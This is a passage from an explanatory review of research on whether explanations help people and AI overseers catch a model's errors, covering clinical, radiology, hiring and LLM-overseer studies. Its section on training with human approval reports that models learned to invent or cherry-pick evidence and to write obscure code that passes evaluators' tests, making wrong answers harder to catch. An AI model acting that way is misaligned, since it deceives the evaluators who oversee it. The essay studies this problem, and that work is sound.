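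How a rationale is presented also affects how easily people can check it. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people reasoning puzzles with explanations from a language model. Some read the explanations as text, while others saw the same content as diagrams, with boxes for claims and lines showing which claims supported or contradicted others. Each person answered 15 questions, saw the explanation for each and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer.

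On the hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a set of clues, the diagram reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 19.9 percentage points compared with text. Participants could find the step where the logic failed. But on puzzles about patterns in pictures, the diagram reduced people's success at correcting the model by 23.3 points. It turned shapes into verbal claims, so people had to keep going back to the picture to check each one.

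Participants were more satisfied with text on the verbal puzzles and with diagrams on the visual ones, although the other format worked better in each case. A company that chose its explanations by asking users what they liked could therefore make errors harder to find.

Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, so it shows which format was better, not whether explanations helped. The mistakes may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers had asked a language model to justify answers they knew to be wrong. In an earlier check of 60 such explanations, half drew a false conclusion from valid evidence and 43 per cent contained problematic evidence, such as invented facts. A model that arrives at a wrong answer by itself might make subtler mistakes.

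### Reasons that people accept either way

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect patients from a biased model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation, and by 4.4 points with one that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

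The researchers also made biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though the highlighted areas had little to do with the diagnosis. The difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

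This result is a serious problem for the argument that people will recognise a bad reason when they see one. Doctors rejected the asthma rule at once, but it was a written statement about a disease, and they were examining the model, not treating a patient. The clinicians in this experiment had to interpret a coloured patch while making a diagnosis, and many didn't know that a model could be biased in this way. A rationale may help more in an audit, where someone is looking for faults, than when it accompanies each decision.

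Explanations sometimes improve people's overall scores without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. Adding an explanation raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice less often with an explanation (37.7 per cent) than without one (40.0 per cent), so the improvement came from following correct advice more often. With a less accurate adviser, the same increase in agreement could have lowered the score.

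*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a similar experiment with language models, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself, because both gave them something to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who based their decisions on the system's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. This is only a correlation, and people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the system.

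Another option is to show people reasons against the system's answer. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used two models that disagreed about hotel reviews. On this task people alone reach at most 62 per cent accuracy and a simple model about 87 per cent. One of the two, the reference model, was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews. People who also saw an argument from the other model followed the reference model's wrong answers less often, and their overall accuracy did not fall. As with debate, the second argument gives the checker a reason to doubt an answer that looks fine by itself.

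A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. About half of the studies provided explanations, and these did not significantly improve decisions, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. This result counts against the assumption that explanations help in general, though an average over so many kinds of explanation can hide a benefit from the few that people could easily check.

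### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a language model on human approval can make its mistakes harder to catch. One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote computer programs. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge each response. They approved more responses from the trained models, even though the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of incorrect responses that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

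The first model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments. The second wrote programs that were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' simple tests. Nobody had asked the models to do this, but the training rewarded whatever the evaluators approved of, and they couldn't check everything in a few minutes.

Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had the correct answers. A company that trained a model to write hiring recommendations would see only that managers approved more of them.

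### How radiologists questioned an AI tool

People in experiments usually work alone on an unfamiliar task for an hour or less. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) instead watched radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital use AI tools in their normal work. The tools were for detecting breast cancer, detecting lung cancer and estimating the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

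Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer consistently took the tool's results into account. When a result differed from their own judgement, they went back to the image and tried to work out what in it might have led to that result. The radiologists in the other two departments did not question the tools in this way and did not use the results in their final judgements.

The lung radiologists had no rationale to check, so they looked for one in the image. They could do this because the tool pointed to something visible and they had time to look again. A recruiter who learns that a system ranked a candidate 40th can't check the ranking in the same way unless the system also shows which parts of the CV affected it. The study describes how the radiologists worked but doesn't show whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

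### What tasks with known answers can show

Nearly all the evidence about human checkers comes from tasks with known answers. Even Dell'Acqua needed a correct answer for each of his 44 job candidates, which an employer wouldn't have.

This makes the successes harder to apply to a hiring committee. A highlighted route through a maze helps because a checker can see whether it crosses a wall, and a checker can test the order of seven objects in a verbal puzzle against the clues. The committee has no comparable test for a rationale that attributes a candidate's rank to her originality, and Fok and Weld's argument implies that such a rationale won't help much. The committee could still check the factual parts, such as whether she wrote the papers that the rationale mentions.

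The failures probably do apply. If explanations make people more willing to accept advice they could have checked, we have little reason to expect people to be more careful when they can't check it.

When correct answers are known, people checking a model can also be told how accurate it is. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another hotel review experiment to measure how well people distinguished the cases where the model was more likely to be right from those where they were. Telling them the model's accuracy helped more than highlighting the words it had used. The bank can't give its loan officers an accuracy figure for refusals, so it can only show them what the model used, which was the less helpful aid in that experiment.

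The committee could measure part of its own performance by planting factual mistakes in some rationales, such as a degree the candidate doesn't have or another candidate's work history, and counting how many its members notice. It could do this without knowing who the best candidate is. The test would show whether members read rationales carefully enough to catch factual mistakes, but not whether they can recognise poor judgement.

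### Language models as checkers

People can't read everything that language models produce, so companies increasingly use one model to check another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how a written account of a model's work affects the model checking it, which the paper calls an overseer.

Each of the 19 tasks was to find a restaurant that met several requirements. In one, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food, good service and low prices. The overseer saw four candidates, extracts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. In the correct version, the assistant recommended a restaurant that met every requirement. In the other, it recommended one that was too expensive, and a reviewer complained about a bad 80-dollar meal for two.

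The recommendation came with one of four accounts of how the assistant had reached it:

1. No account.
2. Four short steps.
3. A longer account that went through each requirement and claimed to have checked it.
4. The same account with an extra claim to have verified one particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed.

The researchers also varied whether each review extract had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five language models made 4,551 usable judgements.

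The overseers were not gullible. They rejected more than 99 per cent of the wrong recommendations whichever account they saw, and nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant had failed. But three of them rejected many more correct recommendations when the account was long:

| Overseer | No labels, no account | No labels, longest account | Labels, no account | Labels, longest account |
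|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less. Without labels, they rose from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent, increases that could be due to chance.

The results without labels are hard to hold against the overseers. If a review complains about high prices and the overseer can't tell which restaurant it describes, rejecting the recommendation may be reasonable. Overseers gave this reason for about 60 per cent of their mistaken rejections in that condition. The results with labels are more troubling because the overseer had all the information it needed. In about half of the remaining mistaken rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. An account stating that everything was checked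 may prompt an overseer to look for proof of every claim.

Length alone doesn't explain the effect. Qwen rejected slightly more correct recommendations with the third account than with the fourth, which was longer. Its stated confidence didn't help identify wrong rejections either, averaging 94.4 out of 100 for those and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

Chen and colleagues suggest labelling the evidence, shortening or removing the account before the overseer sees it, and having separate models check the account and the answer. Their experiment only covered cases where the evidence against a wrong recommendation was visible. A confident account might still hide an error that the overseer can't see for itself. They also didn't test people on these tasks, so their results only suggest a contrast with people, who often become more accepting when they see explanations.

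### The cost of a stricter checker

A checker can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or simply by rejecting more. Suppose she reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, first without rationales and then with them:

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 30 | 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | 45 | 135 |
| Share of rejected outputs that were wrong | 40% | 27% |

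A company that counted only the errors she caught would be pleased, because the number rose from 30 to 50. But she also rejected 90 more correct outputs. If a missed error costs C times as much as a mistaken rejection, the rationales save 20C and cost 90, so they pay only if

20C > 90, or C > 4.5

If redoing a correct piece of work costs 100 euros, a missed error would have to cost more than 450.

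Signal detection theory separates how well a checker tells right from wrong outputs from how readily she rejects them. It assumes that every output gives her some impression of being wrong, that wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, and that she rejects anything above a threshold. The distance between the two averages, called d′, measures how well she discriminates:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

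z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Without rationales, she rejects 30 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the correct ones, which gives −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12. With rationales, she rejects 50 and 15 per cent respectively, which gives 0 + 1.04 = 1.04.

She has become slightly worse at telling errors from correct outputs, and she catches more errors because she rejects outputs more readily. If the company had told her to be stricter and shown her no rationales, with d′ still at 1.12, she could have caught the same 50 errors while rejecting about 118 correct outputs instead of 135.

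The same thing happened to the overseers. Averaged over all five models without labels, d′ was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the longest, while the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 39 to 60 per cent. The overseers missed 1.4 per cent of wrong recommendations with no account and none with the longest. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the experiment, the longest account is worth using only when a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. If only one in ten is wrong, a missed error must do at least 135 times as much harm, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject.

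### Measuring what an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a general method. They value an explanation by how much it improves a decision, rather than by how faithful or understandable it is. To use the method, someone has to specify the possible actions, the possible facts and how good each combination is. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5.

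They then measure three quantities:

- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain by using the information about each case, compared with always choosing whichever action is best on average.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own judgement doesn't already capture.
- The behavioural value is how much people's average score changes when they receive the explanation.

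In the test on hospital records and chest X-rays, the theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available without looking at individual patients. Using the information better could therefore have improved decisions considerably. If the value had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much, and there would have been no point in testing one on doctors.

They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has the model's inputs and output. The explanation is calculated from these, so it contains no new information. It can only help people who can't extract all the information themselves. The proof covers only cases where the checker has all the model's inputs. If the model was given a patient's full history and the doctor hasn't read it, an explanation may tell her something new.

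The explanations tested contained much less information about the disease than the X-rays and records did. Showing a similar past case was more informative than LIME or SHAP, but even with the best explanation, a doctor would still have to consult the patient's own data to make the best decision.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the behavioural value of the rationales is 20C − 90, where C is how many times worse a missed error is than a mistaken rejection. If C is 10, the rationales do as much good as preventing 110 mistaken rejections. If C is 3, they do as much harm as causing 30. The same rationales can therefore help one institution and harm another, even if their checkers respond identically.

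The method requires a definable true answer and some cases in which that answer is known. A bank could use it for approved loans, and perhaps for refusals if a lenient officer had approved some of the applicants whom the model would refuse. The hiring committee can't calculate what a rationale is worth until its members agree on a standard that defines the true answer.
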